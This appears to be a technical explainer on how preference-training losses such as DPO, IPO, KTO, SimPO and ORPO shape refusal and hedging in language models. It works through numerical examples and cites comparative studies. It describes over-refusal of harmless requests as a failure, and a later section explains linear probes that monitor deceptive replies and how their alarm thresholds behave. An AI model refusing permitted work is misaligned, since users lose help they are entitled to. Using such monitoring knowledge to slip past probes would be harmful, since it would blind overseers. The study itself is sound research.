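# How preference optimisation objectives shape hedging and refusal in language models

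## Preference training, refusal and hedging explained

Preference optimisation is a late stage of language model training, which developers apply to a model that can already write fluently and follow instructions. It uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better, and adjusts the model so that responses like the better one become more probable relative to responses like the worse one. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this stage as largely about style and about preferences that are hard to quantify. Style here includes whether a model refuses a request, whether it admits to not knowing, and how firmly it words an answer, all of which depend partly on which responses were marked as better.

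### Log-probabilities, SFT and preference pairs

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole response. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

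The symbol $\pi$ stands for the model, which is called the policy during training. Each token's log-probability is zero or negative, so long responses usually have lower total log-probabilities than short ones. If every token contributes −0.5, a 12-token refusal totals −6 and a 300-token answer totals −150. Refusals tend to be short, so this difference matters whenever a preference pair contains a refusal and a real answer.

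Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes before preference training. Developers collect prompts, pair each with a good response, and train the model to raise the log-probability of each token in those responses. The loss excludes the prompt tokens because the model is meant to learn to produce answers, not questions. Lambert estimates that about a million prompts are enough for a strong general model. SFT doesn't use examples of bad responses. Training on refusals therefore makes refusals more likely, but it lowers the probability of the compliant answer only because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one.

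A preference pair contains a rejected response as well as a chosen one. In the classic set-up, a human labeller reads a prompt and two responses and marks a preference on a scale, which has five or eight points in the versions Lambert describes. Training normally uses only which response was preferred, so it treats slight and strong preferences the same. In much of today's data, the labeller is a language model. UltraFeedback, the first prominent dataset of this kind, used a model to score several responses to each prompt, then paired the top-scoring response with a random lower-scoring one. Two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, were trained on pairs whose chosen responses came from a large model (Qwen 3 32B) and whose rejected responses came from a very small model in the same family (Qwen 3 0.6B).

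Those last pairs are off-policy because other models wrote the responses beforehand. On-policy training uses responses that the current policy generates, although many papers use the term loosely to include responses from the checkpoint just before preference training.

The "chosen" response in a preference pair is only better than the rejected one. Lambert points out that both may be wrong, yet the pair still counts as well labelled. If both overstate their certainty, training will still push the policy towards one of them.

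### From a reward to the DPO loss

The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, a second network that gives each response a score $r(x,y)$, and then use reinforcement learning to make the policy produce responses with high scores. With nothing to hold it back, the policy drifts towards text that the reward model overrates. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for distance from a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training:

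$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses, and it grows when the policy puts probability on responses that were very unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

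Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a single loss on preference pairs can replace both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Lambert's *Lecture 6* goes through the algebra of the four-step derivation line by line.

**Step 1: the optimal policy.** Write the KL term as an average of log-ratios, divide the objective by $-\beta$, and the maximisation becomes a minimisation:

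$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward. It does not sum to one over all responses, so divide it by its own sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. The expression is now a KL divergence between $\pi$ and the normalised denominator, minus the average of $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions match. The best policy is therefore

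$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A toy case shows what $\beta$ does. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a refusal and an answer. The reference model refuses with probability 0.2 and answers with probability 0.8, and the refusal earns a reward of 1 while the answer earns 0. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy refuses 40% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$ it refuses 65% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it almost always refuses.

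**Step 2: the reward in terms of the policy.** Take logarithms of both sides and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

So anyone who knows the best policy and the reference model can recover the reward, up to a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. In the toy case with $\beta = 0.5$, the first term is about 0.59 for the refusal and −0.41 for the answer. These values differ by 1, which is the original difference in reward.

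**Step 3: the Bradley-Terry model.** A preference label records a comparison, so the derivation needs a rule that links comparisons to rewards. The Bradley-Terry model supplies one. It puts the probability that a labeller prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$ at

$$p(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The next step replaces each reward with the expression from step 2. Both expressions contain $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. This cancellation makes the method practical, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response a model could write and nobody can compute it.

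**Step 4: the loss.** Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and choose its parameters to make the observed labels as likely as possible. Let $s_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the amount by which the policy has raised a response's log-probability above the reference model's. The loss to minimise is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(y_c) - s_\theta(y_r)\,]\big)\Big]$$

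The margin is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The difference in the inner bracket, $\Delta$, is the policy's margin minus the reference model's margin, so the loss on one pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)$. At the start of training, the policy is normally identical to the reference model, so their margins cancel and $\Delta = 0$ for every pair, including the pair above in which a short refusal's log-probability starts 144 higher than a long answer's.

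Step 3 is probably the weakest. Raheja and Pochhi's (2026) survey of these methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, lists two ways in which real preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model: they can be cyclic (A over B, B over C, C over A), and they can differ between annotators. The second is a concern for refusal. If half the labellers want a question about lock-picking answered and half want it refused, the Bradley-Terry model can give each response only a single reward, so it treats their disagreement as indifference between answering and refusing.

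### The gradient and its weight

Differentiating the loss shows what a training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\nabla_\theta \Delta\big]$$

The reference model is frozen, so only the policy's margin contributes to $\nabla_\theta \Delta$, and a step along this gradient raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ in front of it weights each pair between 0 and 1. The weight starts at 0.5, climbs towards 1 if the policy moves the wrong way on a pair, and shrinks towards 0 as the reference-adjusted margin grows. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is 0.12 when $\Delta$ is 20 and 0.007 when $\Delta$ is 50. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without the weight can make the language model degenerate.

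A larger $\beta$ makes the weight approach zero at a smaller $\Delta$. At $\beta = 0.5$, a $\Delta$ of 20 reduces it to about 0.00005, so the pair contributes almost nothing to training. This is how $\beta$ keeps the policy near the reference model even though the loss contains no explicit KL term. If 90% of labellers prefer the chosen response, the loss is lowest at $\Delta = \log(0.9/0.1)/\beta$, which is 22 for $\beta = 0.1$ and 4.4 for $\beta = 0.5$.

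However, most datasets hold one label per pair, which amounts to 100% agreement. The formula then has no finite solution, and the weight shrinks without reaching zero. Raheja and Pochhi also note that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not while training approaches it. Among DPO's variants, IPO aims for a fixed, finite margin, while SimPO and ORPO drop the reference model. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two responses, so it can improve even as the chosen response becomes less probable, an effect called likelihood displacement.

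In the November 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert writes that reinforcement learning, which trains on responses the model generates during training, still wins out over simpler methods such as DPO. Recipes such as those for Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 still use DPO as an offline stage that takes little compute, and Lambert thinks it can produce a solid model but not the best one.

### Refusal, over-refusal, abstention and hedging

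A model can fail to give a plain answer for several unrelated reasons, and the replies can look much alike.

Refusal means declining a request because it is harmful or disallowed. For example, a model asked for a nerve agent recipe might reply, "I can't help with making chemical weapons." The model may well be able to answer. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes this point in its definition of "safety refusal".

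Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. For example, a model might tell a gardener who asks how to kill weeds in a driveway, "I can't assist with harming living things." Lambert reproduces a similar reply from the period of Llama 2, a 2023 model family from Meta, in which a model declines to explain how to kill a Linux process and calls it unethical to end "any process or life form". Lambert also warns against blaming the training method alone for such cases, since the developers' data guidelines and the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a deployed model) shape them too.

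Abstention means declining because the model lacks the knowledge or the evidence. When a user asks what a village mayor ate for breakfast on 3 May 1911, a good reply is "I have no record of that, so I can't tell you." Lim and colleagues also count false premises and underspecified problems as causes. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) separates ambiguous questions from gaps in knowledge, which seems right because ambiguous questions, unlike gaps in knowledge, call for a clarifying question.

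Unlike a refusal, a hedged response answers the question, but its wording signals doubt, for example, "The poem is possibly from the late seventeenth century, though the spelling could be older."

Hedging and refusal are quite separate in practice. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) coded the wording of refusals from 16 models and found no hedging in any of them. The study covered only refusals, so it does not show how often the same models hedge when they answer.

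Suppose a researcher measures refusal by counting every reply that contains "I can't". The count includes the first three invented replies but not the hedge. It also can't distinguish a model that declines 45 of 50 harmful requests and 5 of 50 harmless ones from a model that declines 25 of each. Both refuse 50 requests out of 100, although the first separates harmful from harmless requests fairly well and the second doesn't separate them at all. Changes in the count over training are just as hard to interpret. A drop could mean that the model has stopped refusing harmless gardening questions, that it now helps with nerve agents, or that it has begun to make up answers about what the mayor ate for breakfast. The count is useful only when the researcher knows which requests were harmful and which questions had answers.

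Published definitions also differ. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey, uses "abstention" for the whole range, including refusals on grounds of harm and expressions of uncertainty. It also describes partial abstention, where a model says it cannot answer and then offers a guess. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) uses "refusal" only for declining on safety or ethical grounds, and notes that open-source tools for detecting refusals perform much worse than proprietary models. Rates with the same name in two papers can therefore measure different things and come from detectors of different quality.

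### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. A model is well calibrated at 80% confidence if about 80% of the answers it gives with that confidence are right. If only 60% are right, it is overconfident. Expected calibration error, a common summary measure, averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the whole range of confidence.

A model's confidence can be measured by the probability it assigns to its answer or by a figure it states in its response, and the two can differ. Hedges are a rougher form of stated confidence. A model that writes "possibly" before answers that are right 95% of the time is underconfident in its wording. Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge, though. On yes-or-no questions with evenly split answers, a model that guesses at random and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless.

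Preference training can disturb this agreement because labellers react to tone. Lambert lists hedging among the common signs of over-optimisation in early chat models, but also notes that preference data can put too much weight on sounding confident over being accurate. Training can therefore push a model towards more or less hedging, depending on the preference pairs.

### Linear probes, AUROC and false positives

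All the behaviours described so far appear in a model's text, but researchers can also study its activations. These are the vectors, often thousands of numbers long, that each layer produces for every token the model processes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from these activations, such as whether a statement is deceptive.

To fit a probe, a researcher runs texts with known labels through the model and records the activation vector $h$ at one layer. The probe's score is $w \cdot h + b$, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Logistic regression finds the weights that best separate the labelled examples, and the language model itself stays unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on texts not used for fitting, because a probe with thousands of weights and perhaps a few hundred training examples can fit those examples well and still fail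 on new ones.

An even simpler method skips the regression and subtracts averages. Lim and colleagues take the activations at the last position of each prompt and compute

$$d = \frac{1}{|C^+|}\sum_{x \in C^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|C^-|}\sum_{x \in C^-} h(x)$$

where $C^+$ holds examples with the property and $C^-$ examples without it. With harmful prompts in the first set and benign ones in the second, $d$ is what they use as the refusal direction. The recipe sorts prompts by whether they are harmful, not by whether the model in fact refused them. For a model that refuses nearly all harmful requests and few others the two come to much the same thing, but with a heavily over-refusing model they could come apart.

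AUROC measures how well scores rank examples: it is the chance that a randomly picked positive example scores higher than a randomly picked negative one. If two deceptive replies (the positives) score 9 and 4, and three honest ones score 6, 3 and 1, the deceptive reply scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all but 4 against 6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every positive example scores higher than every negative one.

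A working monitor also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of negatives that score above that threshold. With the threshold at 5, the probe catches one of the two deceptive replies and wrongly flags one of the three honest ones, a false-positive rate of 33%. When the target behaviour is rare, even a very low false-positive rate can make most alarms false. If a model gives 100,000 honest replies and 10 deceptive ones a day, a false-positive rate of 1% produces 1,000 false alarms, so at most about one alarm in a hundred is real.

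The two measures can also change independently. Suppose further training shifts the activations so that every score in the small example rises by 3. The ranking stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.83. But two of the three honest replies now score above 5, so a monitor that kept its old threshold would have twice the false-positive rate.

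## One refusal pair under different objectives

Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's email account. A preference pair for this prompt has a 20-token refusal as the chosen response and a 200-token answer with instructions as the rejected one. Training is already under way, and the two responses have these invented log-probabilities:

| | Tokens | Reference model | Policy | Change | Policy, average per token |
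|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (chosen) | 20 | −66 | −64 | +2 | −3.2 |
| Answer (rejected) | 200 | −58 | −60 | −2 | −0.3 |

Training has made this refusal more probable and this answer less probable, as intended. But the policy's margin is still −4, so the answer is about 55 times as probable as the refusal. Under the reference model, the margin was −8 and the ratio was about 3,000. The common preference losses differ greatly in how strongly they would keep increasing the margin from here.

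### DPO

DPO compares the policy's margin with the reference model's, so here the refusal has gained $\Delta = -4 - (-8) = 4$. The loss depends only on this gain, even though the policy's own margin is still negative. At β = 1 the gradient weight $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ has dropped from 0.5 to 0.018, so the pair now contributes little to training while the answer is still more probable than the refusal. At β = 0.1 the weight has dropped only to 0.401.

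Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that if the reference model puts the rejected response ahead by $c$, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once its DPO loss is at or below $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. For this pair, $c = 8$. At β = 0.1, the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.513 and must reach 0.371 before the ranking flips. At β = 1, it has fallen by 97%, from 0.693 to 0.018, but must reach 0.0003.

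DPO often leaves wrongly ranked pairs uncorrected. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, DPO flipped fewer than 10% of these pairs before the model began to overfit. Most of the improvement in the loss came from widening margins that were already positive.

The reference model constrains the policy only through $\Delta$. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that DPO keeps the ratio of the two responses' probabilities near the reference model's ratio, but doesn't keep either probability near its original value. If the refusal fell to −84 and the answer to −80, the gain would still be 4 and the loss would be the same. The policy would then have moved probability to responses outside the pair.

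### IPO

IPO (identity preference optimisation) replaces DPO's curve with a squared distance from a fixed target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

IPO's target comes from a different starting objective. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Azar and colleagues designed IPO to maximise the probability that the policy's response beats one from a fixed comparison policy, minus the usual KL penalty. The best policy for that objective multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{w/\beta}$, where $w$ is the response's average chance of winning. Suppose the comparison policy produces our refusal and our answer equally often, and labellers always prefer the refusal. The refusal's $w$ is 0.75 because it always beats the answer and ties with itself, while the answer's $w$ is 0.25.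 Dividing the difference of 0.5 by $\beta$ gives a target gain of $1/(2\beta)$.

At β = 0.1, IPO's target is a gain of 5. Our pair has a gain of 4, so the push is a fifth of what it was at the start. When the gain reaches 5, the loss will be zero and the policy's margin will be −3, which leaves the answer about 20 times as probable as the refusal. The target covers the full deficit of 8 only if β is 1/16 or less. At β = 1 the target is just 0.5, so IPO would push the gain back down towards 0.5, making the refusal less probable again relative to the answer.

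IPO's limit is useful because DPO has no finite optimum when the labels are unanimous. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) explains that IPO's objective is bounded because a probability of winning can't exceed 1, whereas DPO's implicit reward can grow until it outweighs the KL term. But IPO still constrains only the difference between the two responses, so the fall to −84 and −80 would leave its loss unchanged too.

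### KTO

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) does not compare the two responses with each other. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, started from prospect theory, a psychological account in which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point. In DPO the rejected response acts as that point. KTO uses the policy's average drift instead:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{KTO}}(y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(s_\theta(y) - z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - s_\theta(y))\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

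$s_\theta(y)$ is again the rise in a response's log-probability over the reference model, and $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Since $z_0$ supplies the baseline, each training example needs only a prompt, one response and a label of good or bad. A developer could use logged refusals that reviewers had marked as right or wrong, without finding a better response for each one.

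Suppose $z_0 = 1$, β = 1 and both λs are 1. The refusal's log-probability has risen by 2, which is 1 above the baseline $z_0$, and the answer's has fallen by 2, which is 3 below it. The slope of the sigmoid sets the push on each response, which is 0.197 for the refusal and 0.045 for the answer, out of a possible 0.25. KTO therefore still pushes the refusal up at close to full strength but pushes the answer down only weakly. If both log-probabilities fell by 20, KTO's loss on the refusal would rise sharply because the refusal would be far below the baseline.

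However, the slope shrinks on both sides of the baseline. A refusal that had fallen by 7 would get a push of only 0.0003, while DPO's weight approaches 1 when the model strongly favours the rejected response. KTO's small slope limits the damage from mislabelled examples, but the model could also fail to learn the hardest refusals.

Ethayarajh and colleagues broke preference pairs into separate examples and found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. KTO could also match DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. The separate weights λ_D and λ_U are useful here because a refusal dataset may well contain far more of one label than the other. *MR-Align* (2025), which adapts KTO to train for factual accuracy, lists the same tolerance of imbalance as an advantage.

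### SimPO and ORPO

SimPO and ORPO do without the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, argue that a deployed model generates text from its own probabilities, so training should compare those probabilities directly. They found that after DPO only about half of the training pairs had a higher average log-probability for the chosen response. SimPO's loss uses that average:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

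where $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens and γ is an extra margin that the chosen response has to clear. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5, much larger than is usual for DPO because averages are much smaller than sums, and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. Our refusal averages −3.2 and the answer −0.3. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the expression in the bracket is −6.3 and the gradient weight is 0.998, so SimPO pushes almost as hard as it can.

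ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) adds its preference term to SFT, so that a developer can do both in one stage. Let $p(y)$ be $e$ raised to the average log-probability, which is a typical per-token probability. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_c) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log\frac{p(y_c)}{1-p(y_c)} - \log\frac{p(y_r)}{1-p(y_r)}\right)$$

For our pair, $p$ is 0.041 for the refusal and 0.741 for the answer. The log odds are −3.16 and 1.05, so the log odds ratio is about −4.2 and the weight on the preference term is 0.985. ORPO therefore also keeps increasing the odds of the refusal relative to the answer, and its SFT term further raises the refusal's probability.

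Neither ORPO's loss nor SimPO's has a term that keeps the policy close to its starting point. ORPO's SFT term at least stops the probability of the chosen response from falling, and *ORPO* (2024) presents the method as a way to get more out of the SFT phase. To limit drift in SimPO, Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate, varied data and the tendency of language models to keep what they already know. They measured a fairly small KL divergence from the reference model after training. But they warn that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model degenerates, and that it does not explicitly consider safety or honesty.

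### Why averaging matters for short refusals

Summed and averaged log-probabilities can rank two responses differently. Suppose a model complies with a request 99% of the time, and half of its refusals use the same stock sentence. That sentence has a probability of 0.005 and a log-probability of about −5. Any particular 200-token answer might have a log-probability of −60, because a long answer can be written in a vast number of ways, each improbable. The refusal's summed log-probability is therefore about 55 higher, even though the model almost always complies.

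This is a reason not to read too much into the sign of the margin in our pair, or into rankings by summed log-probability in general. Chen and colleagues use such rankings to study training and do not recommend them as a measure of model quality. DPO avoids much of the problem by subtracting the reference model's margin. A loss that used plain sums with no reference model would already be near its minimum in the stock-sentence example, so it would barely change the model.

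Averaging removes this advantage but changes how hard each token is pushed. In DPO, every token of either response has the same coefficient in the gradient, so the 200 answer tokens going down outnumber the 20 refusal tokens going up. SimPO divides by length, so each refusal token gets ten times the push of each answer token. When the prompt is harmless and the refusal is the rejected response, SimPO pushes each refusal token down ten times as hard as it pushes each answer token up. Refusals share a few stock openings, so this extra push probably carries over to other prompts, where it may help or hurt.

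SimPO also requires much more than parity. If the answer stayed at an average log-probability of −0.3 per token, the refusal would need to average −0.05, or −1 in total, for SimPO's bracket to reach zero. The policy would then produce that exact 20-token refusal 37% of the time. In practice, training would also lower the answer's log-probability, so the refusal's would not have to rise as far.

Meng and colleagues tested SimPO with summed instead of averaged log-probabilities. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a GPT-4 model judges general helpfulness, the length-adjusted win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. The model wrote long, repetitive text. It also learned poorly from pairs whose chosen response was shorter than the rejected one, as is usual in pairs that teach refusal. DPO produced a weaker bias towards long responses than this version of SimPO,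 but a stronger one than standard SimPO.

### DPO with an added SFT term

Another option keeps the reference model and adds a direct reward for making the chosen response probable:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

At β = 1, DPO alone pushes the refusal's log-probability up with a strength of 0.018. Adding an SFT term with α = 0.1 increases that push by 0.1, so most of the remaining training on this pair is imitation of the refusal. The downward push on the answer stays at 0.018. If a developer averages the SFT term over the 20 tokens, the same α adds only 0.005, so a value of α is hard to interpret without knowing whether the term is summed or averaged over tokens.

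If the log-probabilities of both responses fall by 20, the DPO part of the loss stays the same, but the added SFT term raises the total loss by 20α. The reference model therefore restrains the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, while the SFT term discourages the chosen response's probability from falling. However, the SFT term has no target at which it stops, so it keeps pushing up the probability of the refusal's exact wording even after the policy has learned to decline.

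There is some evidence against combining the SFT and preference terms in one loss. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tested variants of ORPO on Llama 3.1 8B. The original version, trained from the base model, had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 14.8%. A separate SFT stage followed by ORPO's preference term alone reached 24.1%, about level with DPO. Keeping the SFT term in the loss after the SFT stage gave only 13.4%. However, they didn't run the same test on DPO with an SFT term, and helpfulness scores don't measure whether the term stopped a refusal from losing probability.

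### Hybrid-DPO

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) calls what happens to our pair at β = 1 "premature satisfaction". It affects "pessimistic" pairs, on which the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. DPO's gradient on such a pair shrinks once the policy improves on the reference model, even if the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability.

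Their fix, Hybrid-DPO, changes one term. Write $m_\theta$ for the policy's margin and $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference model's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Hybrid}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[m_\theta - \max(0,\, m_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]\Big)$$

If the reference model already favours the chosen response, this is ordinary DPO. If not, the loss treats the reference margin as zero. Our reference margin is −8, so the bracket becomes −4 and the weight at β = 1 is 0.982 instead of 0.018. (Hybrid-DPO's short name is HyPO, which Raheja and Pochhi use for a different method that combines offline preference pairs with a KL penalty on fresh samples.)

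The next table shows the pair from the start of training to the point where both responses are at −62. The weights multiply different gradients, so they are best compared within each row.

| Gradient weight | Start (−66, −58) | Now (−64, −60) | Tie (−62, −62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.500 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.401 | 0.310 |
| Hybrid-DPO, β = 1 | 0.9997 | 0.982 | 0.500 |
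| Hybrid-DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.690 | 0.599 | 0.500 |
| SimPO, β = 2, γ = 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| ORPO preference term | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.983 |

At β = 0.1 the gap between DPO and Hybrid-DPO is modest. Yuan and colleagues tried only 0.01 and 0.1 when tuning DPO, so β = 1 makes the problem look worse than it would usually be for a pair with a reference margin of −8. But long responses can have much larger negative margins, and a margin of −80 at β = 0.1 causes the same problem as −8 at β = 1.

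In a comparison with DPO under identical settings on Llama 3 8B, Hybrid-DPO raised the share of held-out pairs with a positive policy margin from 55.9% to 60.4%. GPT-4 preferred its responses to DPO's 55.9% of the time, and training took about as long as with DPO. The gains were moderate, and the policy still ranked about four in ten pairs in the wrong order.

The headline result is larger, with an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, another benchmark with a GPT-4 judge. But that recipe also uses a stronger reference model, already trained with SimPO, and an extra margin like SimPO's γ. On the Llama 3 models, the full recipe beat DPO by an average of 8.9 percentage points. Without the two additions, the lead was 4.7 points, so the change to the loss accounts for about half of the full recipe's lead. None of the tests measured refusal.

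In their conference slides, Yuan and colleagues warn that a policy trained without a reference model may over-optimise and lose basic language ability, particularly when the two responses come from different sources. Chen and colleagues found a related pattern during DPO training. Better rankings went with better responses while the policy was close to the reference model, but further away the rankings kept improving as the responses got worse. A reference model can also help when there has been little SFT. When Gorbatovski and colleagues cut their SFT data to between 1% and 5%, DPO and IPO did better than the methods without a reference model.

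Refusal labels can also be wrong. Suppose a labeller marks a refusal as the better response to a harmless question about killing weeds, when the reference model strongly and correctly favours answering. DPO would change the policy by a limited amount before its updates weakened, but Hybrid-DPO would keep updating the policy until it refused. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify noise in this way. Premature satisfaction therefore limits the harm from mislabelled pairs, although it also hinders learning from correctly labelled ones. A dataset with many borderline requests will contain both kinds.

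### Does the choice of loss matter much?

Two large comparisons suggest that the choice of objective matters less than papers on new methods tend to imply. Gorbatovski and colleagues gave eight methods the same SFT stage, tuned β and the learning rate for each, and compared two features of the losses. One is the score, which can be a ratio to the reference model, as in DPO, or an odds ratio, as in ORPO. The other is the ranking objective, which can be pairwise or pointwise. A pairwise loss depends on the difference between the chosen and rejected scores, while a pointwise loss pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down separately.

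On Llama 3.1 8B, the ranking objective mattered more than the type of score, which made no consistent difference. The four pairwise methods (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) scored between 19.0% and 21.5% on Arena-Hard, and the four pointwise ones between 13.5% and 17.3%. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four, this one gave the largest gap. On a 3-billion-parameter model the results were mixed, and on an easy summarisation task nearly all the methods won over 90% of comparisons.

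Tuning probably explains much of why SimPO and DPO end up so close even though they treat our pair so differently. At β = 0.01, DPO's weight on the pair is 0.49, and it would barely change by the time the two responses drew level. A developer who picks the best β for each loss can therefore remove a good part of the difference between them, but one who keeps a default value can't count on that.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste capacity on shifting all of a prompt's scores up or down, which pairwise losses do not reward. DPO's pairwise loss is unaffected by such shared shifts, so both responses in our pair can lose 20 without changing it. A property that helps on general benchmarks could therefore do harm when the aim is to make a particular refusal more likely. KTO was not among the eight methods, but it is pointwise in the same sense.

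The other comparison, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), tested 20 variants, including DPO itself, on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, with five random seeds for each. DPO averaged 49.8% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, while IPO scored 52.4%, KTO 50.5% and ORPO 53.9%. After correction for the number of comparisons, only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring lower at 38.2%.

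The lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that the methods perform equally. ORPO's 4.1-point lead failed the corrected threshold, so the test could miss differences that a developer would care about. The SimPO result is also hard to interpret. Li lists its settings as β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, but SimPO's inventors recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5. With Li's settings, the weight stays above one half until the chosen response leads by 5 per token, compared with 0.25 at β = 2. Two fluent solutions to the same problem would rarely differ by that much. Yet at 7 billion parameters, SimPO came first of the five offline methods tested, with 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%, so a ranking from one model size may not hold at another.

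Even a perfect ranking on GSM8K would reveal little about refusal, because the model should answer every problem and the benchmark has no equivalent of a harmful request. Higher accuracy is always better, but a refusal policy can fail either by helping with harm or by turning away harmless users.

Li also used different training pairs, built from the model's own attempts at maths problems. Two attempts by one model are likely to be similar in length and probability, so length normalisation and the reference margin have less effect. The two responses in our refusal pair differ tenfold in length, and the pair starts with a deficit of 8. The losses differ most under these conditions.

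Li's results also suggest looking for differences in the behaviour that the pairs train. Across five of the main training methods, the spread of scores at 1.5 billion parameters was 19.3 points on GSM8K, but only about half a point on harder maths and on general reasoning tests, which were not part of the training. For losses applied to refusal pairs, the comparable measures are the rates at which the trained models refuse harmful requests and harmless ones.

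## Training Llama 3 to refuse and getting fewer refusals

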